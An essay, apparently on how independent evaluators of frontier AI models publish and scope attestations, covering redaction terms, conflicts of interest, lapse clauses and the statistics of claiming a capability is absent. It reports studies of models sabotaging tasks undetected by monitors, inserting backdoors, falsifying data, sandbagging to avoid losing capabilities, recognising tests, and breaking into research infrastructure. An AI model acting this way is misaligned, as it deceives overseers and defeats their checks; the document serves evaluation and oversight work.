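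The companion review shows that an awkward finding can be published even when the developer has redaction rights. Anthropic could have redacted non-public information from that text too, but METR still published its doubts about the early warning threshold and the company's "less than two" wording.

### The terms agreed in 2026

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports under those terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited rights to publish, so an attestation from one of them needs to state that evaluator's terms. Readers could not tell which rights applied from a general reference to "Anthropic's evaluator programme".

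OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company explains that the assessors publish independently, but that it can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research gives the fullest account of the terms, in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how far readers can still assess them.

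A further rule bars Apollo from publishing information based on conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The rule protects OpenAI from a report based on one employee's faulty memory. It also weakens interviews as a check on the company. Interviews are most valuable when an employee contradicts the official answer, which is also when OpenAI has the most reason not to attest. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. If no log confirms it, OpenAI can keep the claim out of the report without denying it. Apollo's right to report OpenAI's refusal to attest makes the rule tolerable, but Apollo's reports would be more informative if they gave the number of refusals and the subject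 of each.

In its open letter of September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for more than either company has promised. It wants evaluators to have full editorial control and companies to limit the scope of non-disclosure agreements. Companies could redact material only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. The redaction process would have a time limit, so disputes could not cause indefinite delay. The Forum also wants evaluators to be able to speak to a company's board unfiltered, which would let them report a suppressed finding to people with the power to act on it.

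The letter cites AEF-1 as an example of such terms. The Forum published this standard and checklist for independent evaluations in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce, a nonprofit, founded and chairs the Forum and is also one of OpenAI's four assessors, so the standard comes from organisations it would apply to. An attestation should therefore list the developer's actual powers rather than just say "conducted under AEF-1", though the standard's origin doesn't make its conditions wrong.

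For Model M, such a list could be as short as this:

> The developer could comment on this text, redact confidential information and delay publication by up to 30 days, but it could not veto the text. It asked for nine redactions and withdrew two of those requests after we objected. Two of the remaining seven removed evidence that had made us more worried about Model M. The text was ready on 20 May, and the developer delayed publication by 12 days. We announced this evaluation before it began. The developer withdrew one planned test, on chemistry, in the second week.

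### Does the public need the evidence?

Developers have redacted information on the grounds that it would help malicious actors or competitors. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

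This is partly a safety argument, since a company that thinks AI is advancing too quickly has a reason not to speed up its rivals. The argument is stronger for some items than for others. A detailed account of research bottlenecks could help a competitor decide where to put its best people. A single estimate of overall algorithmic progress seems much less useful, though it might reveal that a line of work had succeeded. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

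Cotra, whose objection to bare verdicts applies here, gives three reasons for publishing as much evidence as possible. Companies would learn about each other's safety practices in enough detail to copy them, which is hard to arrange privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from going faster, could help set standards. And the public could tell good evaluators from bad ones.

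The first of these reasons conflicts with McCandlish's, which is to publish details that rivals can use. The two are compatible only where safety methods can be separated from methods for building stronger models. Techniques for monitoring agents are fairly easy to separate, but evidence about how fast AI is speeding up research is not, because the facts that would help the public judge the danger are close to those that would help a competitor.

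Cotra also doubts that outsiders should be issuing verdicts yet. Cotra thinks the science of losing control of AI is too young for evaluators to "verify" much, that companies' claims are too vague to be cleanly proved or disproved, and that more concrete evidence is needed first. Cotra cites METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in as an example. It included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code, and Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the results about as well as its writers could. Six weeks later, METR published an assessment that readers could not interpret nearly as well as its writers could.

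When the evidence has to stay private, a second opinion can partly make up for readers not seeing it. In its letter, the Forum asks companies to admit several evaluators and let them report where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff. If two organisations read the same redacted evidence and reached their conclusions separately, readers would depend less on the judgment of either. Disagreement within one team is also worth reporting. According to Brinsa, METR's staff were not unanimous about the factor of two.

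### Money, credits and job offers

A developer can also influence a text without the right to edit it, if the evaluator has something to lose. Tech Policy Press describes many assessment organisations as small and at risk of depending directly on the companies they evaluate for money. The Forum's letter would rule out any payment that depends on the findings, along with other significant business between the developer and the evaluator. It also calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report.

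METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it hardly depends on any one client. But METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

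An attestation should give the approximate value of any free model credits the developer provides and state whether the evaluator may use them for anything besides the evaluation. An evaluator with $500,000 in donations and $2 million in credits could truthfully declare that it accepts no payment, yet losing the credits would end most of its work. Restrictions on use matter because credits that are good only for testing Model M are closer to access than to income.

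Bak-Coleman criticises AEF-1 for letting an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and for being lenient about family, friends and colleagues. Bak-Coleman's example is a man who co-founds an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. The father is also being asked to invest in the company. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary.

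The example is exaggerated, but the field is small enough for milder versions to be common. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the independence rules for accountants.

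METR's record counts against the strongest form of that view. It has publicly criticized Anthropic's evidence, including the survey answer that the company miscounted, and it disclosed the November redactions in the first paragraph of its report. But readers can't know which criticisms a less connected evaluator would have added, so they need to know about the connections.

Readers also need to know what the evaluator did about each conflict. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had offered a job to one member of METR's November team, who turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague with no such conflict check that person's work. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1's employment check does not cover pending job offers, so an evaluator could have met the standard without mentioning the offer.

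## When does an attestation stop being valid?

An attestation can be partly out of date on the day it appears. Anthropic said its pilot report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 covered the risks as of summer 2025. Before finishing the report, the company released two newer models that it did not cover, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic acknowledged this and listed circumstances that would cast doubt on the report's argument. An attestation needs a similar list of events or dates after which it no longer holds.

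When an attestation lapses, only its conclusion about the model people are using now expires. If checkpoint M-0503 of Model M answered 11 of 30 pathogen questions in May 2026, that result will still be true in ten years. An error in the test is more serious than a lapse because it undermines the result itself.

### Changes to the model and changes around it

The effect of a change depends on whether the attestation covers the product with its safeguards or what the weights can do without them. In this table, a claim that "narrows" still holds, but for fewer uses.

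| Change | Claim about the product | Claim about the weights | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training or a new checkpoint | Lapses for the new version | Lapses for the new version | Nobody has tested these weights |
| New system prompt | Narrows to the old prompt | Stands | The weights are the same |
| Added tools | Narrows to use without them | Narrows to use without them | Tools can turn advice into action |
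| Safeguards loosened or removed | Lapses | Stands | The tested protection is gone |
| Weights released or stolen | Narrows to the developer's own service | Narrows to attackers within the tested budget | Outsiders can remove safeguards and fine-tune |
| Better harness | Narrows to older harnesses | Narrows to older harnesses | The same weights may now score higher |
| New jailbreak | Lapses until someone tests a fix | Stands | The weights were tested without safeguards |
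| Revised threat model | Narrows to the old threat | Narrows to the old threat | The test addressed a different danger |
| Error found in the test | Needs correction or withdrawal | Needs correction or withdrawal | The result may never have been sound |

A change of settings alone can greatly alter a result. Anthropic (2025) tested Opus 4 on SHADE-Arena, where a model tries to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Opus 4 succeeded in 0 per cent of attempts when the monitor could read its extended thinking, 17 per cent without extended thinking, and 26 per cent when it had a hidden scratchpad instead. These figures come from one round of testing, not from before and after an update, but an attestation that reported only the 0 per cent would have misled readers as soon as someone switched off extended thinking.

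A new model can also look safer on one test and more dangerous on a similar one. In another of Anthropic's tests, a model tries to insert a backdoor while an overseer checks some of its outputs. Opus 4 did worse at this than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, when both knew only how many outputs the overseer would check. When they also saw clues about which ones, Opus 4 succeeded 75.3 per cent of the time in the largest version of the test, against 6.3 per cent for Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic notes that the clues were easy to read, but anyone who had used only the test without clues to decide whether Sonnet 3.7's results still applied would have been wrong.

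Evidence is mixed on whether small amounts of training change a model's behaviour. Anthropic describes alignment as very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning, and says that Opus 4's alignment was still improving rapidly when training ended. But when the company added a few dozen training prompts made with one of its audit tools, it saw no appreciable change, even in the narrow behaviours the prompts targeted. Some updates are evidently harmless, but identifying them requires a retest.

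A better harness may weaken a finding without overturning the conclusion. Anthropic had found that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. METR thought that a very expensive harness, such as one that takes a vote among 1,000 samples, might let the model do many hour-long software tasks reliably. METR did not consider this strong evidence of a sabotage risk, because such harnesses are impractical and hour-long tasks are still far too easy to indicate one.

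More testing can also change the conclusion. OpenAI had judged that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the model met that level, citing additional evidence and evaluations.

Threat models change too. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on 26 May 2026. If an evaluator had attested in April that a model was below the threshold, the statement would still be true of the old threshold but would not show whether the model was below the new one. An attestation that cites a company's policy should therefore give the policy's version number.

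An incident can invalidate some claims without affecting others. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models in the Hugging Face break-in also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. That would have immediately invalidated an attestation that the company's controls could contain the models, but not one about their knowledge of pathogens.

### Existing rules for carrying results forward

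Anthropic's pilot report is the most specific example. It lists 13 claims that its argument depends on, with examples of what would call each into doubt. A newly fine-tuned model needs a new alignment audit before wide use, unless it is a small patch that uses less than 5 per cent of the original fine-tuning compute and that Anthropic does not expect to change the model's alignment. Claims would also come into doubt after, for example, an improvement in reasoning equal to three months of progress at the early-2025 rate, or credible reports that a major government relies heavily on a language model for high-stakes decisions.

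Even numerical triggers can be too loose. One of Anthropic's applies if a new method gives a model less than half Opus 4's failure rate on a sabotage test. Opus 4 failed 74 per cent of the time in its best SHADE-Arena setting, so a new method would have to raise the success rate from 26 per cent to more than 63, and doubling it to 52 would not be enough. Another trigger is a fivefold increase in scale over the previous model that the report covers. Two successive fourfold increases would multiply scale by sixteen without meeting that condition, although the three-month trigger, which Anthropic measures from Opus 4 itself, would probably apply in that case.

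Anthropic worked through all 13 claims for Claude Opus 4.1, ran a lighter audit, and concluded that the report covered that model. METR agreed, based partly on redacted information. The report did not cover Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 because both were more aware of being tested, and Sonnet was also more capable.

METR made a narrower promise when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. It said it would publish an updated review if changes to the public report materially affected its opinions. As worded, the promise covers changes to the report, not to the model. METR also said it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. A later major incident would remove that support, but METR did not promise a new review if one occurred.

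Under the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, a developer must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting a model's risks would fail. It must update its report on the model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that case, such as further training, new tools, a serious incident or better evaluation methods. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the new assessment before putting the changed version on the market. It must also give the EU's AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The AI Office gets access to each update within five business days, but the public may not, so readers of an attestation can't rely on these updates to learn that it may no longer be valid.

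The code also lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older one that has been through the full process. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model must score no higher on light benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and there must be no other known difference that would materially raise the risk. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, such a model can be exempt from independent external evaluation. If the older model loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped, which is a long time to keep relying on the old comparison.

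Company frameworks leave more to the developer's judgment than the code does. The code waives the six-monthly update if a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (such as its access to tools) have not changed, while OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* waives it if the capabilities have not "materially" changed. OpenAI says it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe the risks have materially changed, but it doesn't promise to. It treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, which is a good reason for every attestation to have an expiry date.

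Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. It may depart from a report's safeguards if it tracks noteworthy changes and reports them, generally in a later report. The public might therefore not learn for months that a classifier had become weaker, so an attestation that depends on the classifier needs faster notice.

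### A draft lapse clause

This clause is for an attestation about Model M's public app. The evaluator has set 15 correct answers out of 30 as the score that would cause concern.

> This attestation covers checkpoint M-0503 in the configuration described above and expires on 16 November 2026, six months after testing ended. It does not cover any version with further training, unless we have repeated our test and the score is no more than 2 questions above M-0503's. It also does not cover any version with new tools, a new system prompt or a weaker biology classifier. If anyone publishes or steals the weights, it covers only the developer's own service. It lapses entirely if a new harness brings the score to 15 of 30, or if a new jailbreak defeats the classifier and we have not yet tested a fix. We will review it after any serious incident involving the model and biology. The developer must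 tell us before making any of the changes above, and within two business days of learning of any other trigger. On the first of each month, the developer must confirm in writing that it knows of no unreported trigger, or the attestation lapses. We will announce any lapse, correction or withdrawal within two business days, and the developer cannot edit, delay or veto the notice. The original text will stay online, marked with its current status.

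The six months run from the end of testing because a developer could otherwise keep the attestation valid for longer by delaying publication. Monthly confirmation is required because an evaluator often loses access after the test and may never hear about a change. A developer could still lie, but it would have to do so in writing every month. If the reason for a lapse would help an attacker, as with a jailbreak that still works, the evaluator can announce the lapse immediately and explain it after the fix.

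The notice should also make clear whether anyone made a mistake. "Lapsed" means the attestation was sound but is now out of date. "Corrected" means the evaluator found an error that leaves the conclusion intact, such as one wrong answer key. "Withdrawn" means the evidence never supported the conclusion, perhaps because a filter everyone thought was off had blocked half the questions. After a withdrawal, people need to reconsider any decisions they based on the attestation, so the evaluator should directly contact the regulators and customers it knows about.

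### A small update that raises the score

In June, the developer trains Model M further to improve its tone, using 2 per cent of the original fine-tuning compute. The evaluator repeats its test, and the new checkpoint answers 12 of the 30 questions, one more than M-0503 did.

The attestation carries over, and the evaluator adds the new score to it. It would probably also carry over under Anthropic's exemption for patches and under the EU code, which lets developers disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk. But under those rules the developer makes the judgment, and the patch exemption doesn't require a new measurement. The amount of compute is also a poor measure of what a model learned, since training entirely on virology with 2 per cent of the compute could matter more than training on poetry with 20 per cent.

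Suppose three more updates raise the score to 13, 14 and then 15. Each version gets one more question right than the last, so a rule that compared each version with its predecessor would let the model reach the level of concern without the attestation lapsing. The draft clause compares every version with M-0503, so the attestation doesn't cover the version that scores 14. To make that comparison properly, the evaluator needs to be able to rerun M-0503 after the developer has replaced it, in case the harness or the servers have changed. *Expanding External Access* likewise argues that independent replication requires lasting access to superseded models.

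The margin of two questions is crude. A model with an independent 11-in-30 chance of getting each question right would score 14 or more about 17 per cent of the time without any change in ability. Using the same questions each time should reduce this variation, and a longer test would reduce it further. After a false alarm, the evaluator has to run a fuller retest, which is tolerable if it doesn't happen every month.

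### Triggers that are too tight or too loose

If any change ended an attestation, few would stay valid for a week. A developer might adjust its classifier every Monday, but a careful test can easily take two weeks, so the evaluator would always be attesting to a version that no longer existed and would be tempted to hurry. In October 2024, after finishing a round of its own tests three days late, Anthropic extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Readers would also soon stop reading lapse notices that arrived every week.

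Loose triggers often depend on words such as "materially" or "significantly", which the developer gets to interpret. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only when the company concludes that a model is "highly capable" and the report is significantly redacted. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, calls the first condition "a very high bar" in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic has invited outside reviews anyway, but readers can't rely on a voluntary practice as they could on a trigger.

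It helps to choose triggering events that are easy to observe. When Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed one of its capability thresholds, it committed to writing a sabotage report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Deciding whether one model is clearly more capable than another takes judgment, but much less than deciding whether it could automate a researcher's job. A change to the model's weights is even easier to observe, and it can trigger a small retest first, followed by a full evaluation only if the score changes.

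Putting each claim in its own clause would also prevent many needless lapses. A finding about the classifier could apply to a single version and last a few weeks, while a finding about the weights, from tests without safeguards, could stay valid through every classifier update until its expiry date. An expiry date is still necessary because public harnesses may improve gradually without any single improvement setting off a trigger. Six months matches the EU code and the longest interval in Anthropic's policy, but it is only a convention. Three months would be safer for hacking, where larger token budgets and better harnesses have raised scores so much.

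## Can a statement certify that a capability is absent?

Failed attempts cannot prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability, however many there are, although a single success shows that it has one. An evaluator who wants to reassure readers can choose from several claims that differ more than their wording suggests.

| Claim | What it covers | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| "We did not observe it" | Whatever the evaluator happened to see | An account of where the evaluator looked |
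| "It failed under these conditions" | The tested tasks, configuration and effort | A record of the failed attempts and the elicitation budget |
| "Its success rate is below p" | Further attempts of the same kind | Enough independent failures on a fair sample of tasks |
| "The model cannot do it" | Every prompt, tool and budget, including those nobody has tried | A reason why success is impossible, or failure at something much easier |

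Suppose Model M tries 50 times to break into a simulated power company's network and fails every time. The evaluator can truthfully write that it observed no break-in under the recorded conditions, and it can calculate an upper limit on the success rate under those conditions. But it has no grounds for writing that Model M cannot break into a power company.

The value of "we did not observe it" depends on how likely the evaluator was to observe the capability if the model had it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has some capability. If the evaluator would have observed it 90 per cent of the time, a report of not observing it should lower the reader's estimate to about 4 per cent. If the evaluator would have observed it only 20 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 26 per cent. METR lists "noteworthy absences of evidence" among the grounds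 for its findings on AI agents inside four companies. That is legitimate, but an evaluator who relies on such absences should explain who would have noticed the capability and why they would have reported it.

The best support for a claim that a model cannot do something is a reason that doesn't depend on failed attempts. METR had such a reason when it considered whether companies could monitor their agents' reasoning. The architecture of the companies' most capable models prevented them from carrying out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. Even a claim like this can remain true but become less reassuring if models get better at reasoning without writing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an AISI test of competition mathematics without written reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50 per cent success rate on problems that take a person 3.6 minutes, and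 Astra had the same rate on problems that take 30.9 minutes.

### What a run of failures can show

If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which that probability is 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After Model M's 50 failures, the limit is 5.8 per cent.

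The true rate could be anywhere from zero to 5.8 per cent. At 5.8 per cent, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 99.75 per cent chance of at least one success. To show that this chance is no more than 1 per cent, the evaluator would need to show that the true rate is no more than about 0.01 per cent, which takes about 29,800 failed attempts (100 × ln 0.05 / ln 0.99).

| Failed attempts, no successes | Upper limit on success rate | Chance of a success in 100 more attempts, at that limit |
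|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | Over 99.99% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.75% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 29,800 | 0.01% | 1% |

The 29,800 attempts in the last row would cost $149,000 at $5 each. A government institute could afford that for an automated hacking test, but running that many laboratory trials would be impractical.

Real tests often fall near the top of the table. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 16 trials at each of 15 simulated attacks and recorded a pass if any trial succeeded. The model failed only one scenario, in which it had to forge a trusted certificate and intercept network traffic. By the formula, its success rate there could still be as high as 17 per cent. A "fail" can also be weak evidence that later models will lack a capability. In a scenario about evading a firewall, GPT-5.3-Codex passed, the newer GPT-5.4 failed, and GPT-5.5 passed.

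Rare behaviour is easy to miss in the same way. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task, and the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. An evaluator who stopped at 500 runs would have had a 43 per cent chance of seeing no falsification. In another 20,000 runs, where the prompt explained the harm that false data would do, Astra falsified nothing, which puts the rate for those prompts below 0.015 per cent.

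### What breaks the limit

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, the tasks are representative, elicitation stays the same, and the model is trying. Each assumption can fail without changing the number of attempts in the attestation.

Attempts aren't independent if they share a cause of failure. Suppose the evaluator makes ten attempts at each of five tasks, and the model solves each task either always or never. If all 50 attempts fail, they count as only five independent observations, and the upper limit on the share of such tasks the model can solve is 45 per cent. A broken tool can also spoil a whole batch of attempts.

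Tasks are representative if they are a fair sample of the ones readers care about. Fifty failures against one simulated network put an upper bound on the success rate for that network only, and real power companies may have weaker defences. To make a claim about power companies in general, an evaluator needs to test many different networks, chosen by a method it can describe.

The limit also applies only to the evaluator's own prompts, harness and token budget. The 50 failures put no limit on the success rate of an attacker with a better harness.

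An attempt that the model refuses doesn't test its capability, so if Model M refused 30 of the 50 attempts, only 20 count and the limit rises to 14 per cent. Poor scoring also raises the limit. If the evaluator's software recognises only half of all successful break-ins, the limit doubles from 5.8 to 11.6 per cent. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is harder to correct for because the evaluator may not know that it happened.

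### Failing an easier test

An evaluator can draw a much stronger conclusion if the model fails at something easier than the harmful task. The argument is that any model that could do the harmful task could also pass the easier test, so a model that fails the test can't do the harmful task. This requires the evaluator to set a rule-out threshold before testing, which is the score below which they judge the capability absent.

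STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) gives an invented example in which a developer registers in advance that a score below 60 per cent on a multiple-choice test would be strong evidence against the model having expert-level skill at fixing laboratory problems. This would be strong evidence because science undergraduates score 60 per cent, and choosing from a list is probably much easier than helping someone with a real experiment. A higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and would call for more testing. The developer also discloses its main doubt, that about 30 per cent of the questions concern a narrow set of techniques most weapons projects wouldn't need.

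The argument depends on its first premise, which is more likely to hold for people than for models. A person who can troubleshoot a failed virus culture can almost certainly answer multiple-choice questions about it. A model might have the knowledge but do badly because of the test's format.

Astra's score on one protein test may be an example of a low score that doesn't show a capability is absent. OpenAI gave the model five candidate proteins, exactly one of which would bind to a target, but didn't tell it how many would. Astra scored 0.0 per cent, compared with 7.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who knew there was one right answer and guessed would score 20 per cent, so the zero probably reflects how Astra handled the missing information as well as what it knew about proteins. OpenAI has retired the test, partly because some earlier checkpoints had worked out the number of correct answers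 from a variable name in the test software.

Even if the premise is sound, the score has to be below the threshold by more than chance could explain. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a true ability of 60 per cent would fairly often score 55. The evaluator would need a score of 51 or less to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the model's true ability is below 60 per cent.

Refusals can also make a capability seem absent when it is present. On a 60-question biology test with a threshold of 80 per cent, Astra scored 63 per cent. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90 per cent. This is the right adjustment for a claim of absence, because it gives the highest score the model could have achieved. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. That gives a reasonable estimate of ability, but not an upper limit, since the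 model may do better on the questions it refuses than on the others.

### Why the easy tests are running out

A rule-out test has to be easier than the harmful task but too hard for the model. As models improve, fewer tests meet both conditions. Once a model can do everything that is easier than the harmful task, no rule-out test is left.

Biology is already close to this point for help with known threats. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk have rapidly saturated, meaning that models score close to the maximum. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, with OpenAI's biological filters off, the model was highly capable on every biology benchmark SecureBio used. Astra scored 56 per cent on a virology test for which OpenAI's threshold was 31 per cent,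 based on strong human experts. After adjusting for refusals, OpenAI found Astra above the threshold on three of its four tests of whether a model can help novices. OpenAI is considering retiring two of those three because they may be saturated.

The same has happened to hacking tests. OpenAI has retired two that it used for its "High" capability level, and Astra scored 100 per cent on one of their replacements, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

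Developers have responded with harder tests, but these are less useful for ruling anything out. One of OpenAI's tests of AI research ability consists of 20 problems that each took a team at the company more than a day to solve. None of the three models OpenAI compared in the GPT-5.5 card scored above 5.8 per cent. The capability in question was the skill of a good mid-career research engineer, who might also fail most of these problems alone, so a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks it. (OpenAI used other tests as well. In the same card it concluded that it could "rule this out for GPT-5.4 Thinking", which was the previous model.)

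OpenAI's newer biology tests are closer to the original idea. In one, the model predicts how small changes to a well-studied human protein will affect its function. OpenAI argues that this task is more constrained than designing something new, so a low score may indicate limited ability to help experts create novel threats. Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. It also fell short on the three other tests of this kind, and OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need the company's strictest biological safeguards.

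The thresholds are less reliable than the scores. For three of the four tests, OpenAI calls setting a threshold "difficult", and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The scores are only lower bounds, so they can support a claim of absence only if they are well below the threshold. On the remaining test, about a virus used in gene therapy, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, while a simple baseline scored 0.288. Better elicitation could plausibly close a gap that small. An attestation should therefore state how far the score is from the threshold and how much the evaluator estimates further elicitation might add.

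A developer can also claim absence without any argument of this kind. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* criticises OpenAI's treatment of o3. The model matched or beat experts on most of the biology tests in OpenAI's report, but OpenAI judged it to be only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices and did not explain what results would have changed that judgement.

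### A model that may not be trying

Rule-out tests and failure counts depend on the model doing its best. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would still do so when it had a reason to do badly. The test included information that high scores might lead the model's developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release.

GPT-5.5 did not underperform. It answered every question correctly in two versions of a question-and-answer test, and scored 99.6 per cent on another test where it had an incentive to stay below 50 per cent. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 had deliberately underperformed in 2025 to avoid losing capabilities, so GPT-5.5's results look like progress.

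But GPT-5.5 also showed evaluation awareness, meaning it recognised that it was being tested. Apollo found moderate or stronger signs of this in the model's reasoning in 52 per cent of the samples where it had a reason to fail, and in 0 per cent of the matching samples where it did not. Some of the reasoning explicitly named a "sandbagging/deception eval". The model apparently recognised the test because of the incentive. GPT-5.5 may have had no inclination to sandbag, or it may have recognised a test of honesty and behaved accordingly. The result fits both explanations, and OpenAI acknowledges that the 52 per cent figure makes it harder to interpret. An attestation that reported only the 99.6 per cent figure would be accurate but much too reassuring.

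It isn't clearly a good sign when a model mentions being tested less often. When Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an incentive to answer incorrectly again failed to lower the model's accuracy. OpenAI reports that in about 70 per cent of samples from another of Apollo's sandbagging tests, the model was completely wrong about what the test measured. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the model also said it was being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did, and that OpenAI cautioned against taking this as good news. In discussing the same model, METR said it might become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary tests before release can't settle whether they have, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

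Awareness was common again in Astra, at 41 to 51 per cent of Apollo's samples depending on the reasoning setting. Apollo had three days, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. In its own tests, OpenAI told Astra to underperform secretly, and concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such sandbagging reliably. The statement "we read the model's reasoning and saw no sandbagging" is therefore weaker evidence now than it was for earlier models, although the tests don't show that Astra sandbags by choice, because it was following instructions.

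### Can evaluators detect sandbagging?

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest between two teams. The first prepared five models, trained two of them to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and gave some of the five distracting habits such as double negatives. The second team, which did not know the passwords, had to identify which models were sandbagging.

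In the first phase, the second team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three models that weren't sandbagging. The team was then allowed to train the models and given up to 80 more person-hours. This time it classified two correctly, slightly fewer than random guessing would get on average.

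Training on a single correct worked example from the relevant test restored the sandbagging models' full performance. Training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it was unreliable for detecting sandbagging. But an evaluator claiming that a capability is absent needs the highest score it can get, whether or not the model was sandbagging. It can therefore train the model on a few worked examples, test it on different questions and report the result.

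Taylor and colleagues warn that models locked with a password may be easier to restore than models that sandbag in pursuit of their own goals. They also used only tests with clear right answers, and both sandbaggers were versions of the same open model. Evaluators can't use the method unless the developer lets them fine-tune the model.

Another idea comes from psychologists who test whether patients are faking memory loss. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing will get about 25 right by guessing. The chance of getting 10 or fewer is about 1 in 7,000, so a patient with that score almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models told to underperform. The models favoured particular positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the correct answers. A model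 that always picks option B will score about 25 if the answers are evenly spread, the same as one that guesses. A more capable sandbagger could also imitate a weaker model, as the sandbaggers in Taylor's contest did.

*Propensities Please* (2026) addresses a more basic difficulty, which is that nobody can measure underperformance without knowing the model's true ability. The experiment takes harmless questions that the model has already answered correctly and presents them as a proxy for a dangerous-capability test, so any drop in the score must come from something other than ignorance. It trains the model on invented documents to reinforce this deception, and gives it instructions that favour covert underperformance. An evaluator could use the harmless questions without those instructions. If Model M answered 40 questions about brewing correctly, but only 25 when told they measured weapons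 skills, its low score on the real pathogen questions would be very weak evidence that it lacked the capability. If it still answered all 40 correctly, that would be mildly reassuring, provided it had believed what it was told.

### The auditors' formula

Financial auditors also must reach conclusions without checking everything, and they distinguish two levels of confidence. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who gives reasonable assurance does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low and states the conclusion positively, for example that a company prepared its emissions figures properly in all material respects. An auditor who gives limited assurance does less work, must tell readers that the assurance is substantially lower, and states the conclusion negatively, saying that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the figures are materially wrong.

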